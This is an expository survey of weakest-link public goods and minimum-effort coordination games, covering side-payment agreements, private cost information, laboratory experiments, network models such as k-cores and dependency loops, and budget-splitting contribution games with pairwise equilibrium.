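For example, suppose one country gains 2 from each unit of the good and another gains 8, and each pays half the square of its own contribution. The first country prefers a level of 2 and the second a level of 8, so without an agreement they can sustain at most 2. At that level, the first country's net gain is 2 and the second's is 14. Their total payoff is highest at level 5, where the first country has a net loss of 2.5 and the second a net gain of 27.5. The first would therefore refuse to sign an agreement for level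 5 unless the second paid it at least 4.5. The second could pay up to 13.5 without ending up worse off than at level 2.

Caparrós and Finus prove that this pattern is general. An agreement can raise the level only if the players with the lowest preferred level join it, and without payments those players do better by staying out. If members can pay each other, there is always an agreement that raises the level, leaves everyone better off and gives no member a reason to quit. Identical players need no agreement because they already want the same level.

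These agreements require more than gifts do, because the payment must depend on the recipient joining and the members must carry out what they agreed. Caparrós and Finus also assume that players reach the best available equilibrium, which avoids the coordination problem that makes large groups fail in the laboratory.

### When nobody knows the others' costs

To work out the cap, a player must know what everyone else prefers. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, study players who know their own cost of contributing but know only how likely different costs are for the others.

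In their main example, the benefit from a level G of the good is G − G²/2, and a player with cost c per unit prefers a level of 1 − c. If all the costs were known, the group could reach the level that its highest-cost member prefers. With private costs, the most that a player contributes in any equilibrium is, under a condition on how costs are distributed,

1 − c/H(c)

where H(c) is the probability that all the other players have costs below c. Contributing a little more helps only if all the others contribute more than this player does, which happens when their costs are lower. A player with a cost of 0.25 who thinks there is an even chance that the other player's cost is lower therefore contributes at most 0.5, although both might have been happy with 0.75.

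The loss from not knowing each other's costs can be large. Suppose two players have costs between 0 and 1, and the chance of a cost below c is the square root of c. If they knew each other's costs, they could reach an average level of 1/2. With private costs, the average is 1/3 in the best equilibrium. If a third player with the same odds joins them, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, because each player now has to worry about two others instead of one.

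Players can solve this problem by talking if they can state their exact costs. The group then aims for the level that suits the player with the highest stated cost. Honesty is an equilibrium because a player who exaggerates their cost risks getting less of the good than they want, while the highest-cost player who understates theirs gets more than they want to pay for. But Barbieri and Malueg show that players can't be honest in equilibrium if they can report only whether their costs come from a favorable or an unfavorable range.

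In *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) find that lowering one player's likely costs benefits everyone. A player can therefore benefit from sharing a cheaper technology with the others. They also find that making players more alike can reduce their payoffs, because when costs are private, the outcome depends on how likely each player thinks it is that the others' costs are lower.

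An experiment by Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024, *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*) suggests that uncertainty about the target is especially harmful under the minimum rule. In groups of ten with equal means, each member could avoid a €15 loss if everyone contributed enough. After exchanging non-binding pledges, groups were very successful when they knew that the required contribution was 15 tokens, but almost always failed when it could be anything from 10 to 20. When the group's total contribution counted instead of the smallest, the same kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. The players were uncertain about the threshold rather than about one another's costs, so the result supports the theory only indirectly.

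### An experiment with unequal endowments

Few experiments have given players unequal endowments in a true minimum game. The clearest example is by Lei and colleagues, who tested the theory of gifts with 140 students in New Zealand. The students played thirty rounds in fixed pairs. Each pair had 10 units, which the experimenters divided either mildly unequally (6.25 and 3.75) or very unequally (8.25 and 1.75).

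In each round, players could first give their partner money or contribute directly to the partner's side of the project. Then they chose their own contributions, and the lower total set the level of the good. The payoffs made each player want to spend about two thirds of their money on the good. In theory, the richer player should give 1 unit when the inequality is mild and 3 when it is strong. Either amount should lead to a level of 3, and the form of the gift should make no difference.

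The table compares the average results from the last twenty rounds with two theoretical outcomes.

| | Best equilibrium without gifts | Predicted with gifts | Actual, gifts of money | Actual, gifts in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild inequality** | | | | |
| Level of the good | 2 | 3 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| Richer player's payoff | 25 | 27 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| Poorer player's payoff | 19 | 25 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
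| **Strong inequality** | | | | |
| Level of the good | 1 | 3 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| Richer player's payoff | 19 | 27 | 23.8 | 25.7 |
| Poorer player's payoff | 9 | 25 | 22.0 | 23.1 |

The richer players gave nearly as much as the theory predicts, but the pairs often failed to coordinate on the higher level the gifts made possible. When inequality was strong, both players still did much better than in any equilibrium without gifts. When it was mild, the richer players gave away almost a full unit and ended up with less than in the best equilibrium without gifts. A donor with little to gain from a higher cap can easily lose that gain through poor coordination.

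Gifts of money worked better than gifts in kind when inequality was mild, mostly because pairs who gave in kind wasted more on contributions that their partners did not match. When inequality was strong, gifts in kind worked better, mainly because players spent less on themselves than with gifts of money. Given a choice, richer players preferred to give in kind in both situations, although this was not always in their interest.

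Every version of the experiment gave players unequal endowments and allowed gifts. It therefore shows how well gifts work between unequal players, but not how much inequality itself reduces contributions. Without gifts, real pairs might well have done worse than the best equilibrium in the table.

### Experiments with unequal costs and rewards

In the standard laboratory game, each extra unit of effort costs the same, so a player prefers either the highest effort or the lowest. When costs differ between players, the group can still sustain the highest effort unless someone's cost exceeds the reward. Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006), in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, tested both situations with 80 groups of four students in Valencia.

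Each student chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. In the first ten rounds, each received 8 points for every hour worked by the group member who worked least. In the next twenty rounds, this rose to 14 points. The cost of an hour averaged 7 points in every group, but in some groups it was higher for some students than for others.

| Costs per hour of the four members | Number of groups | Average minimum, rounds 11–20 | Average minimum, rounds 21–30 |
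|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| 1, 9, 9, 9 | 20 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| 5, 5, 9, 9 | 21 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 13 | 20 | 12.7 | 17.3 |

With a reward of 8, every group with unequal costs had at least one member who lost money on each hour of work even if all the others worked as much. The only equilibrium was for everyone to work zero hours, and by the tenth round the minimum was zero in all 61 of these groups. But it was also zero in 16 of the 19 groups with equal costs, where everyone working 40 hours was an equilibrium. Raising the cap would have done little for most groups at this stage, because strategic uncertainty was enough to bring their minimum to zero.

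With a reward of 14, the cap was 40 hours in every group. The groups with costs of 5, 5, 9, 9 and 5, 5, 5, 13 did somewhat worse at first, but the evidence for a difference in their minimums is weak, and no differences were statistically significant in the last ten rounds. This is consistent with the potential function, which depends on the sum of the members' costs, and that sum was 28 in every group. However, the function also favors zero hours whenever the sum is greater than the reward, and many groups did much better than zero.

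Brandts and colleagues expected the members with the lowest costs to lead the others upward. A member with a cost of 1 breaks even on an extra ten hours if each of the other three is 42 percent likely to match it, while a member with a cost of 9 needs each to be 86 percent likely. But when the reward rose, the students most likely to raise their effort by twenty hours or more were those who shared their cost with the most other members. Among students with a cost of 9, 68 percent did so when two others had the same cost, compared with 57 percent when only one did. Students may have found people in the same position easier to predict, or felt more loyal to them.

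Costs mattered more in the following rounds, when members with high costs were slower to follow the leaders. This may explain why a single high-cost member was more of a problem than a single low-cost one. In both kinds of group, the three members with equal costs often led. When costs were 1, 9, 9 and 9, the low-cost member readily followed, but when they were 5, 5, 5 and 13, the high-cost member tended to hold the others back.

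Players can also differ in how much they value success. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011), two groups of three competed for a prize worth 60 to one member of each group and 30 to each of the other two. A group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' total performance. In the weakest-link version, a group's performance was the lowest effort among its members.

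The best equilibrium for each group was an effort of 7.5 from every member. Against a rival group that did the same, the member who valued the prize at 60 would have preferred about 13.7, but the other two would not have matched it. The students' behavior was close to this equilibrium, with similar efforts from all three members and almost no free-riding. But in the version where only a group's highest effort counted, the member with the most to gain made most of the effort.

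Sheremeta also changed one group's valuations to 90, 15 and 15, which kept the total the same but increased the inequality. Under the minimum rule, the group with 60, 30 and 30 was more likely to win. An organization that relies on its weakest performer may therefore get more from spreading its bonuses than from giving most of them to a manager. The results are more encouraging than those from most minimum-effort games, but competition between groups can itself raise effort, so they don't show that unequal members would do as well without a rival.

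## How does it matter who depends on whom?

In the standard game everyone depends on everyone else, but at work people usually depend on only a few colleagues. A network can represent this by linking the people whose rewards depend on each other's effort. Riedl and his colleagues let players choose their partners, but employees often have to work with whoever holds the neighbouring job. When people can't choose their partners, the pattern of links can determine how much effort a group sustains.

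### One effort for all links

Harkins (2016), in *Minimum Effort Games on Networks*, gives each player a single effort level that applies to all of that player's links. Learning a piece of software is an example. A person pays the cost of learning once and then uses the skill with every colleague, but two colleagues can do no more together than the less skilled of them can manage. Player i's utility is

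uᵢ = Σ min(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ½xᵢ²

where xᵢ is the player's effort and the sum runs over the player's neighbours j. The rewards from separate links add up, so a neighbour who does little spoils only one of them. Each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The first costs 0.5, the second 1.5 and the third 2.5.

A player at effort x who does slightly more loses x per unit of extra effort and gains 1 per unit on each link to a neighbour above x, so raising effort is worthwhile if more than x neighbours are above x. A player who cuts back slightly gains x per unit and loses 1 per unit on each link to a neighbour at x or above, so cutting back is worthwhile if fewer than x neighbours are at x or above. The best response is the highest effort x that at least x neighbours match or exceed.

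For example, if a player's neighbours choose 5, 4, 3 and 1, the player's best response is 3, because three neighbours choose at least 3 but only two choose at least 4. An earlier draft, *Network Games with Perfect Complements* (Harkins, 2013), notes a similarity to the h-index, which is 10 for a researcher who has ten papers with at least ten citations each but not eleven with at least eleven each.

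### Finding the best equilibrium

A player who wants to work at level 3 needs three neighbours at that level, each of those needs three as well, and so on through the network. The k-core is the part of a network where such mutual support exists. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) traces the idea to a 1983 article by Seidman. The first step in finding the k-core is to delete every player who has fewer than k links, together with those links. This may leave other players with fewer than k links, so the step is repeated until every remaining player has at least k.

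In a network of five players, A, B, C and D are all linked to one another, and E is linked only to D. To find the 2-core, we remove E. The other four players still have three links each, so they form both the 2-core and the 3-core. To find the 4-core, we first remove A, B, C and E, who each have fewer than four links. This leaves D with no links, so we remove D too, and the 4-core is empty.

Harkins proves that in the best equilibrium each player's effort equals the highest k for which he or she belongs to a k-core.

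| Player | Number of links | Highest core | Effort | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 each |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

D has the most links but works no harder than A, B and C, because E will not go above 1. In a star, where one hub is linked to a hundred others who are not linked to each other, even the hub chooses 1.

No equilibrium can have higher efforts than these. A player who chose 4 would need four neighbours choosing 4 or more, and each of them would need four such neighbours too. Together they would form a 4-core, which this network doesn't have. The equilibrium with the highest efforts is also the best for every player, because a neighbour's extra effort never harms anyone.

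The procedure also works for yes-or-no choices. Suppose people adopt a new program only if at least three of their neighbours do. Gagnon and Goyal showed in 2017 that when everyone has the same threshold, as here, the 3-core adopts it in the largest equilibrium. Langtry and colleagues extended this to people with different thresholds, and found that a related core identifies the smallest equilibrium.

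Harkins also allows for unequal costs. If effort costs A twice as much as before, A's effort is 1.5 in the best equilibrium. B, C and D then drop from 3 to 2, which they can sustain among themselves. In a single project whose reward depended on the lowest effort, they would have to drop to A's level.

### Other equilibria, and what one slip can do

Zero effort by everyone is also an equilibrium. If all of a player's neighbours choose zero, the minimum on every link is zero whatever the player does, so any effort is wasted.

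Because players can choose fractions, there are infinitely many equilibria in between. If A, B, C and D all choose 2.9 instead of 3, none of them gains by going up alone, since no neighbour is above 2.9. None gains by going down either, since that would lose 3 per unit and save only 2.9. The same is true at any other common level up to 3, with E matching the others up to a level of 1.

Players can leave zero effort more easily than the other levels. The first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so if one player moves up to 0.5 and stays there, each neighbour does best to follow. When everyone is at 1 and one player moves up to 1.5, the neighbours have no reason to follow, because the extra effort would cost them at least as much as one link can return.

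A small slip by one player can leave several players permanently worse off. Suppose A slips from 3 to 2 for one round, and in every later round all players choose the best response to the round before. In the next round, A returns to 3, but B, C and D drop to 2 because each has only two neighbours left at 3. A then drops again because the others are at 2. All four stay at 2, each worse off by 0.5. A slip by E would not spread, because D has three neighbours at 3 without E.

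In a ring of five players, each has two links and the best equilibrium is 2, but a single slip to 1 eventually brings all five down to 1. Removing one link turns the ring into a line, where the best equilibrium is only 1. But the line recovers from small slips, because each neighbour of the player who slipped either has another neighbour to rely on or can wait for that player to return.

Harkins gives an exact condition for the best equilibrium to recover from every small slip. Each player whose effort is c must have at least c neighbours who work at least that hard and would still do so without their link to that player. If any player fails this condition, the equilibrium is fragile. When everyone has the same number of links, each player needs all of them to sustain their effort, so the best equilibrium is always fragile.

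Those are also the only networks in which the best equilibrium maximizes total welfare. In the five-player example, a planner would raise E's effort from 1 to 2. E's payoff would fall by 0.5 and D's would rise by 1, raising total welfare from 19.5 to 20. E has no reason to do this, because half the reward from their link goes to D. The price of stability is therefore about 1.03 here, and Harkins proves that it is below 4/3 in every network. It approaches 4/3 in a star as the number of players around the hub grows.

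Harkins expects that if players keep making errors, play will end up near the equilibrium with the highest potential. In the example, A, B, C and D then choose 1.5 and E chooses 1. These levels are half the planner's because the potential function counts the reward on each link only once. The rising cost of effort leads players to choose intermediate levels here rather than the lowest or highest possible. This prediction is theoretical, as Harkins did not run an experiment.

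### Chains and loops

In Harkins's model, any two linked players depend on each other, so each may hold back out of doubt about the other. In many working relationships, only one side depends on the other. On an assembly line, a worker near the end depends on the care of earlier workers, whose pay may not depend on what happens further down the line.

*Coordination in the Network Minimum Game* (Hoelzemann and Li, 2021) tested how much it matters who depends on whom, with 421 participants in Sydney. Players stayed in the same group and position for ten rounds and chose efforts from 1 to 7. In each round, a player earned 6 Australian dollars, plus 3 dollars for each unit of the lowest effort among themselves and the people they depended on, minus 2 dollars for each unit of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned 13 dollars. A player who chose 7 but depended on someone who chose 1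 lost 5 dollars. Participants were paid for one round, picked at random.

In a simple chain, each player depended only on the one before. In a dense one-way network, each depended on everyone earlier in the order. Hoelzemann and Li turned either network into a loop by adding a single link, which made the first player depend on the last.

Without a loop, the first player depends on nobody and earns a dollar more for each extra unit of effort, so they should choose 7. The second player can work this out and should also choose 7, as should the third, and so on. Everyone choosing 7 is therefore the only equilibrium. The extra link closes the loop, so the first player also depends on someone and this reasoning has no starting point. Everyone choosing the same effort is then an equilibrium at any of the seven levels, as in the standard game.

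The table gives average effort in the tenth round.

| Network | Players | Without a loop | With a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair who depend on each other | 2 | – | 4.50 |
| Simple chain | 3 | 6.52 | 4.13 |
| Simple chain | 4 | 6.70 | 4.13 |
| Simple chain | 6 | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| Dense network | 6 | 6.72 | 2.08 |
| Dense network | 12 | 7.00 | – |

Most rows are based on ten groups of each kind, but there were only nine chains of three and two groups of twelve. The difference between the chain of six and its loop could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The other differences are clearer, and the effect is very large in the dense network, where one link out of sixteen makes the difference between success and near-total failure.

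Effort rose over the ten rounds in the networks without loops. In the dense network with a loop, it fell from an average of 3.3 in the first five rounds to 2.3 in the last five. The players in this network had learned to predict one another, and by the end their choices were on average within half a unit of the best response, but they had settled on effort levels near the bottom of the scale.

The length of a loop made no clear difference to effort. In simple loops of two to six people, average effort was between 4.1 and 4.9, with no sign of a decline in longer loops. The number of people each player depended on did matter. With these payoffs, a player in a simple loop breaks even on choosing 7 rather than 1 if the one person they depend on is 67 percent likely to choose 7. The last player in the dense network depends on five others, and each of them has to be about 92 percent likely to choose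 7 for that player to break even. In the standard game, a larger group makes loops longer and also gives each player more people to depend on. Hoelzemann and Li's results suggest that large groups fail mainly because each player depends on more people.

Even in the successful networks, people who depended on more of the others, directly or indirectly, tended to be a little more cautious. In the chain of six, average effort fell from 6.8 for the first player to 6.0 for the last.

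The networks without loops might have succeeded because the first player set an obvious example. To check this, Hoelzemann and Li added to the loops of six a seventh player who depended on nobody. When the first member of the loop depended on the new player, the original six averaged 3.9 in the simple loop and 1.7 in the dense one, slightly less than before. A good example is apparently not enough when the person who sees it also depends on someone else in the loop.

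Removing a loop is difficult for an organization because it changes what people are paid for. The first player in a chain earns 3 dollars per unit of their own effort, whatever anyone else does. An employer can offer that only by measuring each person's work separately. If an airline could tell how well the cleaners had worked, it could pay them for it directly, and they would no longer need to guess what the fuel team would do. If it can observe only the departure time, all the crews are still playing the standard game.

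More links can make coordination easier. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, study a network in which every link is a separate two-player stag hunt. Each player chooses either a hard task or a safe one for all links. The hard task subtracts θ from a player's reward for each link and adds 1 for each neighbour who also attempts it. When players follow the logit rule, more links make it more likely that everyone ends up choosing the same task. Rewards add up across links, so a player with many links has more to lose from a wrong choice and makes fewer errors. In Hoelzemann and Li's game, by contrast, an extra link can lower the minimum that determines a player's reward but can never raise it. The shared choice in Wang and colleagues' model may still be the worse one, since the safe task is the more likely outcome when θ is above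 one half.

### When people copy success

People in a large organization may copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of working out a best response. In *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010) ask which outcome prevails in the long run when players behave this way. In their model, every link runs both ways, and a player's reward depends on the lowest effort among the player and all of the player's neighbours. Players copy the highest earner they can see, except for very rare mistakes in which a player chooses at random.

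If players can see only their own neighbours, they end up at the lowest effort in every network. As in Crawford's evolutionary account, a player who slips to a lower effort than the others earns more than they do, and so sees no reason to go back. A series of single mistakes is therefore enough to bring everyone down, while getting back up takes several mistakes at once. Players who choose best responses instead of copying others also end up at the lowest effort.

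The outcome can differ if players sometimes also hear how people beyond their own neighbours are doing, so that news of a success can spread through the whole network. The result then depends on the size of the smallest neighbourhood, counting the player at its centre, and on the largest number of neighbourhoods that have no member in common.

- If there are more separate neighbourhoods than people in the smallest one, everyone makes the highest effort in the long run.
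- If there are fewer, everyone makes the lowest.
- If the numbers are equal, any common effort level can prevail.

For effort to start rising, one player and all of that player's neighbours must try a higher effort at the same time. The central player then earns more than anyone else in the network, so others copy that player. This is easiest in the smallest neighbourhood. A move to lower effort requires a mistake in every separate neighbourhood. Otherwise, one neighbourhood still has a player who earns the most at high effort, and the others will copy that player again.

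In a star of nine people, the smallest neighbourhood has two members, the hub and one other. Every neighbourhood includes the hub, so there is only one separate neighbourhood, and the lowest effort prevails. If the hub is instead linked to four managers, each linked to one other person, the group still has nine people and its smallest neighbourhood still has two members, but there are four separate neighbourhoods and the highest effort prevails. If everyone depends on everyone, there is only one separate neighbourhood, so the group ends at the lowest effort however much its members know about one another.

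Reaching the good outcome could take a long time. Even when the smallest neighbourhood has only two members, both have to choose the highest effort by mistake in the same round. If each person makes a mistake one percent of the time, the expected wait is on the order of ten thousand rounds, a thousand times the length of a typical experiment. A firm could shorten the wait by asking one small, fairly separate team to work at the highest level and then telling everyone else the results.

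## What changes when effort comes from a budget and is split among projects?

In Harkins's model, a person who has learned a piece of software can use it with every colleague. But time spent with one colleague leaves less for the others. In Anshelevich and Hoefer's network contribution game, players have to divide their effort in this way.

### The rules of the game

Player v divides a budget Bᵥ among two-person projects, which are the links of the network. If the partners in project e contribute x and y, each of them receives

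hₑ(min(x, y))

where the reward function hₑ never falls as effort rises. A player's payoff is the sum of the rewards from all of his or her projects, with nothing deducted for effort. The partners do not have to share the reward. Each receives all of it, as two friends both enjoy a friendship.

Suppose A, B, C and D stand in a line and each has a budget of 1. A and B share a project, and so do C and D. These two outer projects pay each partner 1 per unit of matched effort. B and C share the middle project, which pays each of them M per unit. The table shows what everyone earns when M is 100 and A and D put their whole budgets into the outer projects.

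| Where B and C put their budgets | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the outer projects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B in the middle, C in the outer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both in the middle | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

When B puts a unit into the project with A, B gives up what that unit could have earned in the middle project. That is 100 if C would match it there and nothing if C would not.

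Anshelevich and Hoefer leave open what happens in their networks if players incur a cost for effort instead of drawing on a budget. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013) makes that change in a related game. It finds that if every unit of a player's total effort costs the same, the inefficiency can grow in proportion to the number of players. If each further unit costs more than the last, the inefficiency stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of players.

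### Half of total welfare is a potential function

When one player moves effort between projects, the partners' rewards in those projects change by exactly as much as the player's own, so total welfare changes by twice the change in the player's payoff. In the table, if B alone moves to the middle, A and B each lose 1, and the total falls from 4 to 2. Half of total welfare is thus a potential function for the game.

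The outcome with the highest welfare is therefore always a Nash equilibrium. If a player could gain by deviating unilaterally, the deviation would raise welfare above its maximum, which is impossible. So a Nash equilibrium always exists, and the price of stability for Nash equilibria is 1.

In the laboratory game with fifteen players, by contrast, the potential was highest at the lowest effort, where everyone was worst off. The difference comes from the sizes of the projects. Whatever those sizes are, the potential is the sum of the projects' rewards, with each reward counted once. If all projects have the same number of members, the potential equals total welfare divided by that number. But when the laboratory game is translated into budgets, the shared project has fifteen members and each private project has one. The potential then includes each private reward in full, but includes the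 shared reward only once even though fifteen people receive it.

When projects differ in size, the best outcome may not be an equilibrium. Anshelevich and Hoefer give an example in which only one player has any effort to contribute and the highest contribution determines the reward. Suppose this player belongs to two projects and can support either one. The first gives 1.1 to each of its two members, and the second gives 1 to each of its three. The player chooses the first, so total welfare is 2.2 instead of 3.

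### Why Nash equilibrium allows too much

When partners match each other's contributions in every project, nobody can gain by changing alone. Adding effort to a project does not raise the reward unless the partner adds effort too, and withdrawing effort never raises it. Every matched outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including the one in which nobody contributes.

Zero effort is not a very convincing prediction, though. Unlike a player in the laboratory, a player with an unspent budget can offer it to a partner without losing anything. The outcome in which B and C both stay in the outer projects is harder to dismiss, because all four players have spent their budgets and each would lose by changing alone.

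Total welfare in that outcome is 4. If B and C both moved to the middle, total welfare would be 2M, the highest possible total when M is at least 2. The price of anarchy for Nash equilibria is therefore at least M/2, which is 50 when M is 100 and grows without limit as M increases.

However, the bad outcome also becomes less plausible as M grows. B gives up 1 by moving to the middle and receives M if C moves too, so moving raises B's expected payoff if the chance that C moves is greater than 1/M. This is the break-even probability b/a from the standard game, with the payoff B gives up on the outer project as the cost of effort. When M is 100, B only needs to believe that this chance is slightly above 1 percent. In the 1990 experiment, most fixed pairs reached the highest effort even though the break-even probability was 50 percent. The unlimited price of anarchy is therefore better evidence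 that Nash equilibrium is too weak a test than that real partners would waste such an opportunity.

### Letting two partners move together

Anshelevich and Hoefer use a stricter test, called pairwise equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which no two linked players can both gain by changing their choices together. The two players may rearrange their whole budgets, not only the parts that go to their joint project.

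If M is greater than 1, putting all effort in the outer projects is not a pairwise equilibrium, because B and C would both earn more by moving to the middle project together. Zero effort is not one either, because any two partners would gain by starting to work together. In any pairwise equilibrium, B and C earn M each, and A and D earn nothing because they have no other partners.

Joint moves matter because the lower contribution determines the reward. If the higher contribution determined it instead, a player who wanted more effort in a project could supply it alone. Anshelevich and Hoefer prove that under that rule, whenever two partners can both gain by moving together, at least one of them can also gain by moving alone.

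A joint move by two players can lower total welfare. If M is 1.5, B and C each gain 0.5 by moving to the middle, but A and D each lose 1, so total welfare falls from 4 to 3. Half of welfare is therefore not a potential function for moves by pairs, and the best outcome need not be a pairwise equilibrium. Some games have no pairwise equilibrium, but in many of those that do, the best possible welfare is at most twice that of any pairwise equilibrium.

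This loss depends on the assumption that players cannot pay one another. A would pay almost 1 to keep B in their project, and B would need only a little more than 0.5 to stay. The same is true of D and C. If such payments were possible and both outer pairs agreed on them, B and C would have no reason to leave.

### What the test assumes about agreement

Pairwise equilibrium makes sense if two partners can talk, find a change that benefits them both, and trust each other to carry it out. It rules out coordination failure in the two-player laboratory game. At every common effort below 7, both players would gain by raising their effort to 7 together, so only the best of the seven equilibria remains.

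But the players in that experiment could not talk, and even the fixed pairs usually needed several rounds to reach the best equilibrium. Pairwise equilibrium can identify the outcomes that would last once partners can agree, but it doesn't explain how people who have to guess each other's choices would reach those outcomes.

Allowing pairs to agree does not help a project with three members, because two of them cannot raise the minimum without the third. All seven equilibria of the laboratory game remain. For projects with more than two members, Anshelevich and Hoefer define a setwise equilibrium, in which no subset of one project's members can all gain by changing their efforts together. Under this definition, the only equilibrium left in the laboratory game is the one where everyone chooses the highest effort, whether the group has three members or fifteen.

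That prediction is much less plausible for fifteen people than for two. The mixed results of announcements in groups of nine suggest that agreement gets harder as a group grows. Anshelevich and Hoefer mainly study projects with two members, where it is most reasonable to assume that partners can agree.

Agreement between pairs may also fail to produce an efficient outcome when people benefit from links they do not belong to. Bloch and Dutta (2008) describe six people in a line who pass information to one another in *Communication Networks with Endogenous Link Strength*. The strength of a link is the sum of what its two members invest in it, and the value of any two people's connection equals the strength of the weakest link between them. If each person has 60 units to invest, the five links might have strengths of 75, 70, 70, 70 and 75. Everyone would gain if all five had a strength of 72,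 but four people would have to change their investments at once. No two people can both gain by changing their investments together, because strengthening one of the three weakest links leaves the other two at 70.

### How partners might settle on an amount

Two partners who are willing to work together may still disagree about how much effort to contribute. If one has better alternatives than the other, there may be no joint change that is best for both. Anshelevich and Hoefer consider only joint changes that benefit both partners and in which each partner's new plan is the best reply to the other's.

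When projects have diminishing returns, the partners can find such a change with a simple rule. Each partner works out how much to contribute if the other would match it, and they settle on the lower amount. For example, if one would contribute five hours and the other three, both contribute three, and the first puts the remaining two hours to their best use on other projects. They make the change only if both gain. The lowest preferred level similarly limits a group with unequal incomes, but here a person may prefer a low level because of other projects rather than a lack of means.

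Suppose the players start from any allocation and, in each round, a randomly chosen player or pair makes the best available change. Anshelevich and Hoefer prove that if all rewards depend on the lower contribution and returns diminish strictly and smoothly, play approaches a pairwise equilibrium. But the changes can keep shrinking, so the players may never reach it exactly.

With increasing returns, the same process can go on forever, even when everyone has the same budget and a pairwise equilibrium exists. Anshelevich and Hoefer show this with nine players who each have a budget of 2. The central player contributes 1 unit to each of two very valuable projects and has no reason to change. The partners in those projects match this contribution, leaving each with only 1 unit for other projects, so they act as if they had smaller budgets than the others. The remaining players then keep switching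 between projects. The cycle would end if one pair accepted an improvement slightly smaller than the best available, but neither partner has a good reason to do so.

### Other models of divided effort

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, introduced an influential co-author model with a similar motivation. Their researchers choose whom to work with but not how to divide their time among them. The test of stability is also weaker, because people can change only one link at a time. In the line of four, such a test would not rule out the outcome with all effort in the outer projects, because B and C would have to withdraw effort from those projects in the same move to have any for the middle one. Jackson and Wolinsky found that sometimes no stable network is efficient.

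Bloch and Dutta's model is closer to Anshelevich and Hoefer's, since its players divide a fixed endowment among links and its main stability test allows the same joint moves. But its players also benefit from their partners' partners, and the value of an indirect connection is usually the product of the strengths of the links along the path. When investments in a link add up, the most efficient network is a star.

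A star does badly when the lower investment determines a link's strength. With seven people, the hub can give each of the other six only a sixth of its endowment, and the rest of what those six have is wasted. Counting only direct links, the total benefit is then twice one person's endowment. In a circle where everyone gives half to each neighbor, it is seven times one person's endowment. Bloch and Dutta prove that this circle is the only efficient network for three to seven people, and that no individual or pair can improve on it in a group of any size. This result depends on indirect connections, without which six people in three separate pairs would do as well as six in a circle.

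Stable matching is an older problem in which each person has at most one partner. A matching is stable if no two people would both rather be with each other than remain as they are. Anshelevich and Hoefer point out that when both members of a pair value their match equally, stable matching is a version of their game in which nobody can split a budget. Even when players may split their budgets, if all budgets are equal and returns are strictly increasing, each project in a pairwise equilibrium receives either the whole budget of both partners or nothing.

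In shared effort games, players also have budgets, but they divide the value of a project instead of each receiving all of it. Polevoy, Trajanovski and de Weerdt (2014), in *Nash Equilibria in Shared Effort Games*, study a rule that divides a project's value equally among everyone who contributes at least a certain fraction of the largest contribution to it. In the simplest case, a project's value is proportional to the total effort put into it. If there is no minimum contribution, all players share every project equally and want to put their effort where it creates the most value. Polevoy, Trajanovski and de Weerdt showed in *When Effort May Fail* (2023) that every Nash equilibrium then maximizes total welfare, whether or not the players have equal budgets.

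A minimum contribution can leave a shared effort game with no equilibrium unless players randomize. In an example from the 2023 paper, one scientist has 5 hours and another has 20. To count as an author of a paper, each must do at least a fifth as much work as the other. One paper is worth 4 per hour of work and a second is worth 2. If both scientists put all their time into the first paper, it is worth 100 and each receives 50. Neither can gain by changing, because an hour on the first paper brings a scientist half of the 4 it adds, and an hour spent alone on the second also brings 2.

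If the second paper were worth 3 per hour, the scientist with 20 hours would want to move some time to it, and no equilibrium would exist. There would also be no equilibrium if both papers were worth 4. The scientist with 5 hours could not protect an equal share of both papers, because the other could put nearly all 20 hours into one of them and shut that scientist out. The exact condition that Polevoy and colleagues derived for two players requires the scientist with less time to have at least 8 hours.

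Equal budgets would solve the problem in this example, but not in every shared effort game. Suppose that both scientists have 20 hours, the two papers are equally valuable, and an author must do at least 60 percent as much work on a paper as the other to share its value. If each spends 10 hours on each paper, either can gain by moving all 20 hours to one paper. The other would then need 12 hours on that paper to get a share but has spent only 10, so the one who moved takes its whole value. The condition shows that no other division of their time is an equilibrium either.

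## Do equal budgets guarantee a stable outcome?

Equal budgets guarantee a pairwise equilibrium when no project has diminishing returns. A pairwise equilibrium also exists, whatever the budgets are, when no project has increasing returns. Anshelevich and Hoefer prove both results for two-person projects in which the lower contribution determines the reward, and they show that a pairwise equilibrium may not exist in the remaining cases.

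| Returns to joint effort | Pairwise equilibrium with equal budgets? | With unequal budgets? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing or constant in every project (convex) | Always | Not always |
| Diminishing or constant in every project (concave) | Always | Always |
| Increasing in some projects, diminishing in others | Not always | Not always |

Equal budgets therefore make the difference only in the first row.

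### Pairing off the best projects

The proof for convex rewards constructs a stable outcome step by step. All players start out unassigned. Each step takes the two unassigned players whose joint project would give the highest reward if both put their whole budgets into it, and assigns them to it full time. The procedure ends when no two unassigned players share a project.

Suppose three colleagues, A, B and C, have one day each, and each pair shares a project. When both partners spend a fraction x of the day on their project, each receives 10x² if they are A and B, 8x² if they are B and C, and 6x² if they are A and C. The recipe pairs A with B, who earn 10 each. C has a free day and earns nothing.

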